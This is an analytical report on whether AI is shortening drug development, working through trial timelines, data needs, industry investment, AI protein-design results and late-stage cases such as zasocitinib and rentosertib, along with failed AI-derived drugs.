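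Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 to other researchers in mid-2021, only five years before mid-2026. The ten drugs in the 2024 count had finished Phase II by December 2023, so their makers would typically have chosen the molecules by the end of 2018, before AlphaFold 2 existed. Almost all of the Phase II record therefore reflects methods that companies have since replaced.

The table uses the same durations to project dates for a molecule that a company selects at the end of 2026. The last column assumes that AI saves as much time as Deep Phenotype considers realistic.

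| Step | Usual duration | Usual finish | Finish with the largest AI saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 12 months | End of 2027 | Autumn 2027 |
| Phase I | 18 months | Mid-2029 | Spring 2028 |
| Phase II | 30 months | End of 2031 | Autumn 2030 |
| Phase III | 30 months | Mid-2034 | Early 2033 |
| Application to launch | 18 months | End of 2035 | Mid-2034 |

Other sources give similar or later dates. An analysis of real programmes by DiMasi and colleagues found a mean of 80.8 months from the first human dose to the application and 16 months for the regulator's review, for a total of 96.8 months, which is within a month of Paul's. BIO's average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval would move approval to mid-2038. All of these dates assume that the drug succeeds at every step, but fewer than one in ten drugs do.

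### Why AI saves so little of the nine years

Deep Phenotype divides the 108 months into four parts. Patients spend 54 months taking the drug while researchers follow them, regulators spend 16 months reviewing the application, and preclinical work takes 12. The remaining 26 months are overhead, such as opening trial sites and cleaning data. Deep Phenotype assumes that AI could remove 40 to 60% of the overhead and 10 to 25% of the preclinical work, but none of the rest:

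0.40 × 26 + 0.10 × 12 = 11.6 months

0.60 × 26 + 0.25 × 12 = 18.6 months

The saving is 11 to 17% of the total. Deep Phenotype points out that the cuts of 30 to 50% that vendors often promise mostly apply to the overhead, not the total.

The division is rough and has errors in both directions. The 54 months of observation all come from Phases II and III, so the calculation treats all of Phase I as overhead. That makes the saving look too large, because researchers have to dose and watch people in Phase I too. But recruiting patients for a Phase III trial took about 18 months on average in 2016–2019, and Deep Phenotype counts most of that time as observation, because the first patients are already taking the drug while the last are still enrolling. Faster recruitment could shorten that time. If observation takes up 40% of the total instead of half, the saving rises to roughly 15 to 23%.

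Better measurements could save more time. If a blood test after three months reliably predicted how patients would be doing after two years, trials could be much shorter. But showing that the test predicts the outcome would first require following patients for the full two years.

Rau gave MedCity News a similar reason for doubting that AI would cut ten years to two. Even if a company does everything perfectly, Rau said, "we're still going to have to wait for the biology to work". Rau put the limit at about five years. It is unclear whether this meant that development would always take at least five years or that AI could save at most five, but the result is the same when starting from ten years. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, also gives a figure of five years, but for discovery. According to Fortune (2026), Marshall thinks AI could eventually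 cut the average discovery time by that much, but cannot remove the need for safety trials in people.

Some critics therefore think the money is going to the wrong place. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that spending billions on faster preclinical research will not change regulation or the laborious process of running clinical trials. Teslo compares medicine to housing, which has become more expensive even though builders have known for decades how to build better homes.

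### What delay can and cannot explain

Because of the delay, good evidence would be missing even if AI worked. The delay would hide a failure for just as long, so it is no reason to think that AI works.

Some earlier technical changes took years to show in the failure figures. According to Deep Phenotype, poor absorption and related problems caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000, after companies began testing for them early with fast laboratory methods. Failures from lack of efficacy did not fall over the same period. Early testing worked because researchers could measure absorption cheaply and quickly, so it is a good precedent for using AI to design molecules but a weak one for using it to choose targets.

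Shaywitz compares AI in drug research to computers in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. Supporters of AI can take some comfort from that, though many other technologies never had a late surge.

If the argument is right, later groups of AI-derived drugs should do better than earlier ones. So far, Phase I results do not show this. The IQVIA Institute's more recent cohort had a success rate of 75%, compared with 87.5% in the 2024 count. The samples are small and the definitions differ, so this does not establish that AI-derived drugs are getting worse, but anyone who expects rapid improvement has to explain why the first comparison shows a slightly lower rate.

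Success rates can also rise faster than the nine-year timetable suggests. The drugmaker AstraZeneca reviewed its failures from 2005 to 2010, found recurring problems with the choice of target, the amount of drug reaching it and the choice of patients, and made its teams address them. The share of its candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This is the company's own account, and other things also changed in those years. But a company can apply better judgement to drugs it already has in trials, so if AI were already much better than people at predicting which drugs would fail, some of the benefit should appear well before 2031.

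### What Koller thinks is missing

Koller is a machine-learning researcher who taught at Stanford for almost 20 years and founded insitro in 2018. Her essay, *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, divides the work into finding a mechanism that drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and testing the drug in patients. Most AI effort goes into making the drug. Insitro summarizes the essay as saying that companies are building "better keys" for the "wrong locks", meaning better drugs that act on the wrong mechanisms.

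This diagnosis is close to that of Bender and colleagues, but Koller is more specific about the remedy. Many biological datasets record what cells look like in healthy and sick people, but drug makers need to know what happens when they intervene. Koller wants far more data from perturbation experiments, in which researchers switch off a gene or add a compound and measure how the cell responds. DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes a target that insitro's software had ranked highly. The company dropped it because the supporting data could not show that the target caused the disease.

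Koller estimates that the data needed are about a thousand times what exists. Deep Phenotype gives the arithmetic. Humans have roughly 19,400 genes that code for proteins, and one atlas found 475 types of cell. Switching off each gene in each type of cell would take:

19,400 × 475 ≈ 9.2 million experiments

Researchers have tried around 10,000 distinct perturbations, roughly a thousand times too few. Testing genes in pairs would take close to 90 billion experiments, even without varying the dose, the timing or the stage of the disease.

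The factor of a thousand depends heavily on how one counts. The same page describes X-Atlas/Pisces, a 2026 dataset from the AI-native biotech Xaira, which covers the whole genome in 16 kinds of cell. Counting each gene in each kind of cell separately gives about 310,000 experiments, roughly a thirtieth of 9.2 million. Xaira's 2025 dataset covered just two kinds of cell, so the number is growing quickly. However, the 16 are laboratory cell lines and stem cells, which can behave quite differently from the cells in a patient, so Koller could reasonably answer that most of these experiments barely count towards her total.

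Even a complete map of cells would leave much of Alzheimer's disease unexplained, because the disease involves many kinds of cell interacting over decades. Mice do not normally develop it, so researchers have engineered more than 100 kinds of mice to imitate it. The two they use most reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in human patients. An AI model of Alzheimer's therefore has to learn mostly from human data, whereas AlphaFold could learn from the proteins of any species.

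Others expect technology to close the gap, though they disagree about how. Semafor describes a future in which robots run laboratories day and night and new instruments measure thousands of proteins in a blood sample. Plesa (2026) argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* that more of the same measurements would not help much. The standard way to study a white blood cell kills it and records 20,000 variables once, so it cannot show how the cell chases a bacterium from moment to moment. Plesa wants instruments that can measure living cells quickly and in detail, but no current instrument does all of that.

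Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, because insitro's business rests on generating such data. The company has collected more than 20 petabytes from automated cell experiments, raised about $800 million, and earned about $150 million from partnerships with Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly and Gilead. After eight years it has yet to test a drug of its own in people, though one is approaching its first trial. Other companies have bought drugs that were already in trials, but Koller refused to, because such a drug's success would prove nothing about insitro's methods. That decision is to her credit, but it means there is no clinical evidence yet for the approach she recommends.

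In a 2024 interview, Koller declined to predict what would happen within five years. She repeated the common observation that people overestimate what technology will do in two years and underestimate what it will do in ten.

### Why Lilly is investing anyway

Rau said AI's benefits so far lay outside discovery, but also told MedCity News that discovery probably had "the biggest potential" of any part of the business, though it was "one of the hardest to crack". Rau thought nobody sensible would expect people in lab coats to do most of the discovery work in the 2040s and 2050s. *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem* (Hudson, 2026) reports Ricks's guess that people know 10 to 15% of human biology. Ricks has approved the spending despite those doubts.

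The models on Lilly's supercomputer are meant to help the company's scientists test ideas for new therapies. Explaining to Fortune in 2025 why a general model of the life sciences was not enough, Rau said, "We want one that knows Lilly." A separate $1 billion laboratory with Nvidia, in South San Francisco, brings together staff from different fields to work on drug discovery.

TuneLab, which Lilly launched in September 2025, gives small biotechs access to some of these models, so they can use what Lilly has learned from its research without repeating it. Kevin Gade, an investment analyst quoted in The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026), thinks AI will have to "apprentice under successful scientists" for a long time to work. A large drugmaker with decades of experiments is better placed than a start-up to offer that apprenticeship.

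Lilly also pays other companies for discovery work. Its agreement with Insilico to produce new drug candidates is worth up to $2.75 billion, but Lilly pays only $115 million of that upfront, or about 4%. In agreements of this kind, most of the rest is due only if drugs pass agreed milestones. Lilly was also among the main early investors in Insilico's Hong Kong stock market listing in December 2025, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. Bessemer Venture Partners reports that Lilly also pays Chai Discovery a yearly fee in the tens of millions of dollars to use its AI models for designing biologics.

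The Nvidia laboratory and the upfront payment to Insilico come to $1.1 billion, only 1.7% of one year's revenue for Lilly. A new drug with a tenth of Zepbound's 2025 sales would bring in more than that every year. Lilly can therefore justify the spending even if it thinks success is unlikely, so the investments show only that the company takes the possibility seriously.

The same caution applies to other investment in the field. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026, partly to move its programmes towards human trials. It had no drug in trials in January of that year. Anthropic and OpenAI bought small biotechs during the year, and one of Anthropic's purchases gave it its first drug programmes. Dogum lists these deals with some enthusiasm but is still highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

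### What newer systems have done in the laboratory

The best evidence that AI methods have improved comes from the laboratory, where results take weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models had previously dominated this work.

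In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins that bind to a chosen spot on a larger protein. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) lists five human proteins as targets. GPT-6.2 proposed how a minibinder and its target might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that fit. Specialised models supplied amino acid sequences for those shapes and helped choose which designs to test. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

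The results varied a lot between targets. According to the Japanese news site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound to IL-17A, a protein involved in psoriasis, and only one bound to TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number for each target, the success rates ranged from less than 2% to 28%. The average rate would be a poor guide to how the model might do on a new target.

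A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different sets of targets. In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, 128 still bound to their targets (70%). So did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of antibody drugs (66%). Changing an antibody's sequence while preserving its binding is easier than designing a new binder from scratch, but drugmakers often need to do it, for example to make an antibody more stable.

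OpenAI's strongest model, which it has not released, did better than GPT-6.2 on most computer tests. One test was to design a protein around a specified structural feature. The unreleased model met the requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the test answers may have been in its models' training data.

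It is impressive that a general-purpose model can do this at all, since two or three years earlier the task required specialised software and people who knew how to use it. But finding a protein that binds is only the start of developing a medicine. The protein must also bind at a site where it changes what the target does, and it must not provoke the immune system. OpenAI lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety among the properties it has yet to test.

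The target must also matter to the disease, and the experiment provides no information about that. Doctors already prescribe antibodies that block three of the five targets (IL-17A, VEGF-A and PD-L1), so researchers know from earlier drugs that blocking them can help patients.

Protein designers get their answers quickly, but answers about whole patients take years, as Reis-Filho and Chang point out. Automation widens this gap by speeding up laboratory tests. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly of Ginkgo Bioworks describes giving an OpenAI model control of a robotic laboratory. After six rounds of experiments on making proteins without living cells, the model had beaten the previous best result by 40%. Kelly credits round-the-clock work and data shared across a hundred parallel ideas, not superior intelligence. Six rounds of Phase II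 trials, each lasting 30 months, would take 15 years.

### Recursion and the broken promises

Supporters have been promising results for a long time, which is the most awkward fact for their case. Recursion, founded in 2013, began by photographing cells under many different conditions and training software to spot compounds that made diseased cells look healthy. In 2024 it merged with Exscientia, the British company that had helped create DSP-1181. Thirteen years after its founding, Recursion has no drug on the market. Transformer notes that no drug described by its maker as discovered by AI is on the market either.

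Other early companies have done worse. *AI in pharma* (2026), from the newsletter Diving into Genetics and Genomics, reports that BenevolentAI, a British pioneer, laid off another 30% of its staff, closed its American site and planned to leave the stock market. It also revisits predictions from 2023 and still cannot name a clinical success that happened because of AlphaFold.

Najat Khan, who runs Recursion, concedes part of the criticism, saying that the first wave of AI drug companies lacked data and drug-hunting judgement, meaning the experience to know which molecules are worth pursuing. This is plausible, since many of the founders came from computing. It is also convenient for a newer leader, because it puts the failures in the past and makes the current company sound different. The claim cannot be tested until drugs chosen under the new approach finish Phase II.

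Khan's main evidence of improvement is the cancer drug that Recursion designed in about 18 months instead of the usual four years. Saving 30 months is a large gain for the design stage, but development takes another nine years, so it shortens the whole 13-year path by 19%. Adding Deep Phenotype's savings in trials and preclinical work brings the total down to between nine and nine and a half years. Patients would welcome a drug four years earlier, but anyone who expected AI to bring new cures within a few years would still be disappointed.

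Recursion's lack of a marketed drug is only weak evidence that its drugs are worse than anyone else's. A company that started work in 2013 and took the usual 13 years would be launching its first drug in 2026, if that drug succeeded. At BIO's rates for 2011–2020, a company with ten drugs entering Phase I would have only a 56% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming they succeeded or failed independently. The lack of a marketed drug is much stronger evidence against the claim that AI would make the whole process dramatically faster, because a company that could do that should have had time to finish by now.

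Primack and Rychlewski argue that rhetoric is no substitute for results. Rau agrees at least about the rhetoric, calling overhyping "a potential killer for this industry". Investors may fund a company for five years on the promise of a quick drug, then leave just as its first real trial begins.

In a newsletter on 13 November 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that AI could lower the cost of a successful drug by improving success rates and shortening approval times, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI cutting costs of drug development*. Three months earlier, the same firm had published Koller's essay, with its estimate that AI could cut the time from choosing a molecule to launching it by at most 17%.

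Supporters cannot keep using the argument from delay forever. Companies that chose their molecules at the end of 2023 already had AlphaFold 2 and the early diffusion models, and at the usual pace those drugs should finish Phase II around the end of 2028. If they do no better than competing drugs, supporters could still point to drugs developed with the systems of 2026, whose Phase II results are due around 2031, but the argument would be less convincing the second time.

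## What the drugs in late-stage trials show

Phase II results for drugs chosen with today's methods are years away, but a few older AI-derived drugs have gone past Phase II. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought from the biotech Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion, has completed its main Phase III trials and is under FDA review. Rentosertib, Insilico's pill for lung scarring, entered Phase III in September 2026. An asthma antibody is also at that stage, and a personalised cancer therapy has succeeded in Phase III.

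The drugs in late-stage trials are a biased sample, because drugs that failed earlier never reached Phase III. Their trials can show what AI contributed to a particular medicine, but they are a poor guide to how often AI-derived drugs succeed.

### Zasocitinib in psoriasis

In plaque psoriasis, the immune system causes raised, scaly patches of skin, partly through a signalling protein called IL-23. An enzyme inside immune cells, TYK2, passes the signal on, so blocking TYK2 reduces the inflammation. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a pill that does this, deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), since 2022.

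Psoriasis trials use a score called PASI, which combines the area of skin affected with its redness, thickness and scaling. PASI 90 means the score has improved by at least 90%, and PASI 100 means completely clear skin. The review *JAK-STAT pathway-associated skin diseases* reports that 33% of patients taking 30 mg of zasocitinib a day in a Phase IIb trial had completely clear skin after 12 weeks.

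Zasocitinib's Phase II result held up in two much larger Phase III trials. Takeda's trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients and compared the drug with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that 69 to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, against 11 to 13% on placebo. On average, about 30% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

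Another Phase III trial is more informative about the molecule itself. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that 606 adults took either zasocitinib or deucravacitinib for 16 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib, 30 mg a day | Deucravacitinib, 6 mg a day |
|---|---|---|
| Completely clear skin (PASI 100) | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| At least 90% improvement (PASI 90) | 62.5% | 34.0% |
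| Doctor's overall rating of "clear" | 43.2% | 18.5% |

The difference in complete clearance is 22.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 16 to 29), which is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. For every four or five patients who took zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib, one more had completely clear skin.

This trial nearly separates the quality of a molecule from the choice of target, which drug trials seldom do. Both drugs block TYK2 by binding to the same regulatory part of the enzyme, so the difference in results must come from the molecules or their doses. A different molecule for the same target more than doubled the share of patients whose skin cleared, though Bender and colleagues may still be right that biology is the main obstacle for the industry as a whole.

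In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, lead investigator Stein Gold (2026) gives two reasons for the gap. Zasocitinib is far more selective for TYK2 over the closely related JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, and it blocks IL-23 for 24 hours, compared with just under five hours for deucravacitinib.

The second reason is probably more important for efficacy. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Graham Heap, who leads the zasocitinib programme at Takeda, described tests on healthy volunteers' blood that were combined with a model of drug levels in the body to predict how much each drug would block TYK2. The prediction was about 91% of TYK2 activity over a day for zasocitinib, and only 24% for deucravacitinib at its usual dose. The same tests predicted that deucravacitinib would block only about 3% of JAK1 activity, so it was hardly blocking the wrong enzymes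 anyway.

Some of the gap may therefore be due to dose. Takeda compared its drug with the 6 mg dose of deucravacitinib that doctors prescribe. That is the right comparison for patients, but it does not show how well deucravacitinib would have done at a dose that blocked TYK2 as thoroughly as Takeda's drug did.

An improvement like this would not appear in a phase success rate. Deucravacitinib got through Phase II, Phase III and regulatory review, so it counts as a success at every step. Zasocitinib will count the same way if the FDA approves it. AI could therefore make approved drugs considerably better without changing the likelihood of approval.

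The side effects look manageable. The most common in the Phase III programme were colds and acne, and Stein Gold noted that acne was slightly more frequent than with deucravacitinib. Up to 93% of patients who responded by week 24 kept their response until week 40 or 52, depending on the trial.

The FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review in September 2026, and the European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the American decision. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so approval would come about seven years later. It usually takes nine years to get from choosing a molecule to launching it. The shorter time isn't evidence of what AI can do in clinical trials, because psoriasis trials can measure their main result after 16 weeks, whereas trials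 for many other diseases need a year or more.

### A target that others had already tested

Nimbus did not need AI to find TYK2. The abstract of its 2023 discovery paper, reproduced in RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of the TYK2 pseudokinase domain in complex with TAK-279*, cites human genetic studies and clinical results as support for blocking the enzyme. (TAK-279 is Takeda's code for zasocitinib.) Minikel and colleagues found that targets with this kind of genetic support are more likely to lead to an approved drug.

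Other companies' TYK2 pills have also done well. The Biotech Times' *Alumis files NDA plan for envudeucitinib after Phase 3 psoriasis data* (2026) reports that 54% of patients in envudeucitinib's Phase III programme had completely clear skin at 48 weeks. A third TYK2 pill, nomelcitinib, beat placebo in Phase III, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *In topline phase 3 results, nomelcitinib improved PASI 90 and PGA 0/1* (2026). Nobody can rank these drugs against zasocitinib without a direct comparison, especially when some results are from 48 weeks and others from 16. But when several pills for the same target all succeed in Phase III, much of their success is due to the target.

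### Is zasocitinib an AI drug?

In 2016, Nimbus teamed up with Schrödinger, which sells molecular simulation software, and they began designing zasocitinib. According to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024), they first targeted the part of the TYK2 enzyme that carries out its chemical reaction. This part is almost identical in JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, and drugs that block those enzymes can cause heart problems and blood clots. The team designed 4,000 promising molecules and used simulations to score them for potency, selectivity and solubility. Chemists made 46, and nine met all the project's requirements.

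Then scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could be much more selective if it bound to TYK2's regulatory part instead. Nimbus and Schrödinger switched to that site, screened 2.4 million commercially available compounds by computer, and found three promising families. They chose one partly because its shape and electrical properties resembled a structure Bristol Myers Squibb had published. Within two years of the switch, they had the molecule that became zasocitinib.

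The main tool was free energy perturbation, which predicts how a change to a molecule will affect its binding. The software simulates the movement of the atoms while it gradually turns molecule A into molecule B. It does this once with the molecule in the protein's pocket and once with it in water, and works out the energy cost of the change in each setting. The difference shows how much better or worse B should bind:

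ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)

A negative result means B binds more tightly. At room temperature, each 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes the binding about ten times as tight. The same calculation on JAK1 shows whether the change also makes the molecule bind to the wrong enzyme. The final molecule binds to TYK2 about 1.3 million times as tightly as to the matching part of JAK1, a difference of a little over eight kilocalories per mole. *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review, traces this selectivity to a difference of one amino acid between the two proteins.

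This method calculates binding from the forces between atoms, whereas a machine-learning model predicts it from patterns in earlier data. Many people would call only the latter AI, and Schrödinger's account of the project does not mention AI or machine learning. The discovery paper's abstract credits "computational physics-based predictions".

Machine learning did play some part. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, according to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker. But Peter Tummino, the company's head of research, who co-wrote the discovery paper, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

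People further from the laboratory use the label more freely. Heap, at Takeda, said that Schrödinger "uses AI assisted design" and that AI let the chemists consider far more compounds. BioSpace's headline and *Advancing therapeutic frontiers* both call zasocitinib "AI-designed". Tummino has no obvious commercial reason to play down his company's technology, so his reluctance to use the label deserves more weight than the headlines.

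Zasocitinib counts as an AI-derived drug if any use of machine learning in its design is enough. Under Stańczak and Niazi's stricter test, it counts only if machine learning measurably helped to make it. Applying that test requires knowing which compounds the chemists would have made with the physics simulations alone, and Nimbus has not published that comparison.

Any definition an analyst chooses has to apply to failures as well. Schrödinger also used its simulation software to design SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug it abandoned after patients died. An analyst who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI because Schrödinger's software shaped it should count SGR-2921 as a failure.

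A loose definition also means that zasocitinib would not be the first AI-derived drug to win approval. In early 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and suggested baricitinib, a pill that Eli Lilly already sold for rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA approved baricitinib for hospitalised adults with Covid-19 in May 2022. A month earlier, the FDA had approved BXCL501, the reformulated sedative, for agitation in people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. In both cases, AI helped to match an existing drug to a disease. The AIAIAI.FYI tracker's statement that no AI drug has full FDA approval covers only drugs that AI "discovered or designed", which excludes both of these.

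So Lilly itself has sold a medicine for a use that AI suggested. This is consistent with Rau's remark about discovery, because Lilly and its partner Incyte had found the molecule years earlier by other means.

### Rentosertib in lung scarring

Rentosertib is a much better test of whether AI can choose a target. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason and makes it progressively harder to breathe. AI proposed both the molecule and its target, TNIK. According to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker, one of the drug's lead investigators says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

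Insilico's discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* repeats the 18-month figure but applies it to the whole period from target to Phase II, which would have to include the animal safety work and Phase I as well.

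People were still involved throughout. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, points out that Insilico's two patents on rentosertib name only human inventors. American courts have held that an inventor must be a person, so the patents don't show how much of the work AI did. But the label fits rentosertib far better than zasocitinib.

After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a Phase IIa trial in China with 71 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four groups of nearly equal size. Patients took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

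The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It normally falls as the disease advances. In the group taking 60 mg once a day, it rose by an average of 98.4 mL, while in the placebo group it fell by 20.3 mL, as *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports. (*ERS Congress 2025*, a conference summary, puts the gain at 188 mL, but the published trial gives 98.4 mL.)

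A rise of any size is encouraging in a disease that usually gets worse. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients. Xu and colleagues, who published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, gave 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Combining the uncertainty in the two groups gives a rough interval for the difference between them:

118.7 ± 1.96 × √(44.6² + 48.9²) ≈ −11 to 248 mL

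The numbers under the square root are the standard errors implied by the two published intervals. The result is compatible with a very large benefit and, barely, with no benefit.

Insilico tested three dosing schedules, and the widely quoted figure comes from the one that did best. Results in small groups vary partly by luck, so the best of several usually overstates the treatment's effect. Two of the groups also took the same 60 mg a day, one as a single dose and the other as two 30 mg doses. A convincing explanation of the drug's effect would need to account for any difference between their results.

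Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years, and experimental drugs not described as involving AI have produced encouraging early results too. In a 36-week Phase IIa trial, patients on buloxibutid gained an average of 23 mL of lung capacity, while the control group lost 114 mL. Another drug, bexotegrast, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial, but its maker, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a larger trial in 2025 on the advice of independent safety monitors. Early gains in lung capacity are therefore a fairly weak guide to whether a drug will become a treatment.

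The Phase III trial should give a much clearer answer. It aims to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare rentosertib with placebo over a year. If half of them take the drug, each group will be about nine times as large as in Phase IIa. That would cut the error due to chance to about a third if lung capacity varied by the same amount as in Phase IIa, but it may vary more over a year than over 12 weeks.

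The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. Since every trial centre is in China, regulators elsewhere may want evidence from patients in their own countries. Insilico has also planned a smaller Phase IIa trial in the United States, with 60 patients.

Success in Phase III would be the best evidence so far that AI can find a target that matters to patients. Failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because earlier targets for this disease had failed to produce effective therapies, according to the discovery paper. A single failure by Insilico therefore wouldn't show that AI is worse than other methods at finding targets.

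### An asthma antibody with a known target

GB-0895, from Generate Biomedicines, is an antibody for severe asthma that blocks TSLP, a protein that triggers airway inflammation. The AIAIAI.FYI tracker lists two Phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, with the first patient dosed in January 2026 and main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

Generate describes the antibody as "optimized using AI" to bind very tightly to TSLP and last longer in the body. Patients would need an injection only every six months. Tezepelumab, an antibody the FDA approved in 2021, already treats severe asthma by blocking TSLP, usually with an injection every four weeks. As with zasocitinib, AI contributed to the molecule, and earlier work had already shown that the target matters.

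If GB-0895 succeeds, patients could have two injections a year instead of 13. That would be a real benefit, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat asthma.

### A cancer therapy designed for each patient

Merck and Moderna use an algorithm differently, to tailor a therapy to each patient. The therapy, intismeran autogene, trains the immune system to attack the patient's tumour. Technicians compare DNA from the tumour and from healthy tissue to find the tumour's mutations. An algorithm then predicts which of the resulting abnormal protein fragments the immune system is most likely to recognise. Moderna makes a strand of mRNA that carries instructions for up to 34 of these fragments. The patient's cells then produce the fragments, which trains immune cells to recognise them.

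Patients receive the therapy with Keytruda, an existing Merck drug that helps immune cells attack tumours. In an earlier trial of 157 people who had undergone surgery for melanoma, a skin cancer, adding the therapy to Keytruda reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 44%. Merck and Moderna have since announced that their Phase III melanoma trial met its endpoints for survival without the cancer returning and survival without it spreading to distant parts of the body.

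Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but add that it is more about decisions for individual patients than about developing drugs. That distinction is reasonable but undersells the therapy a little, because the mRNA is new for every patient, even though Keytruda is an old drug. Sorting through each tumour's mutations by hand in time to treat it would be impractical.

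The Phase III result shows that the combination works better than Keytruda alone. It doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed, because the comparison group did not receive mRNA with targets chosen in a simpler way. If the immune system responds well to almost any reasonable selection of mutations, simple rules might have worked nearly as well. Merck and Moderna could test this by comparing two selection methods, but companies have little commercial reason to run such a trial once the product works.

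### Drugs that failed, and why

The failures are as informative as the successes, but people often lump the failures together. A drug can fail because it doesn't work, because it isn't safe, or because it isn't worth the money even though it is safe and effective.

| Drug and disease | What software contributed | Last stage | How development ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Phase I | Dropped despite good safety |
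| BEN-2293, eczema | Target | Phase IIa | No clear benefit |
| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use for a known compound | Phase II | Early signs of benefit did not last |
| SGR-2921, acute myeloid leukaemia | Molecule | Phase I | Two deaths |
| VRG50635, motor neurone disease (ALS) | Target | Early-stage trial | Did not move forward |

SGR-2921 is the clearest safety failure. Schrödinger ended development in August 2025 after concluding that the drug had contributed to the deaths of two patients. The company's simulations are good at predicting how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, but they cannot predict whether patients already seriously ill with leukaemia can tolerate having that protein blocked.

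In April 2023 BenevolentAI announced that BEN-2293, a treatment it had developed for use on the skin, was safe but had not reduced itch or inflammation significantly more than placebo. The company had used its software to choose the drug's target, a family of receptors involved in itch and inflammation.

REC-994 shows that promising early results may not last. Recursion had matched the compound to a disease in which clusters of malformed blood vessels can bleed into the brain. In 2024 it reported that the drug was safe and that brain scans suggested smaller lesions in patients on the higher dose. The apparent effect disappeared after longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

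REC-994's history is a reason for caution about REC-4881, a former Takeda cancer drug that Recursion is testing in people with an inherited condition that fills the bowel with polyps. In December 2025 the company reported that the total burden of polyps had fallen by a median of 43% after about three months. The trial had no placebo group, and only about a dozen patients had results that could be assessed. The effect is larger than the one on REC-994's scans, and doctors can count and measure polyps directly, so it may well last. But it would take a comparison with untreated patients to show how much of the change came from the drug.

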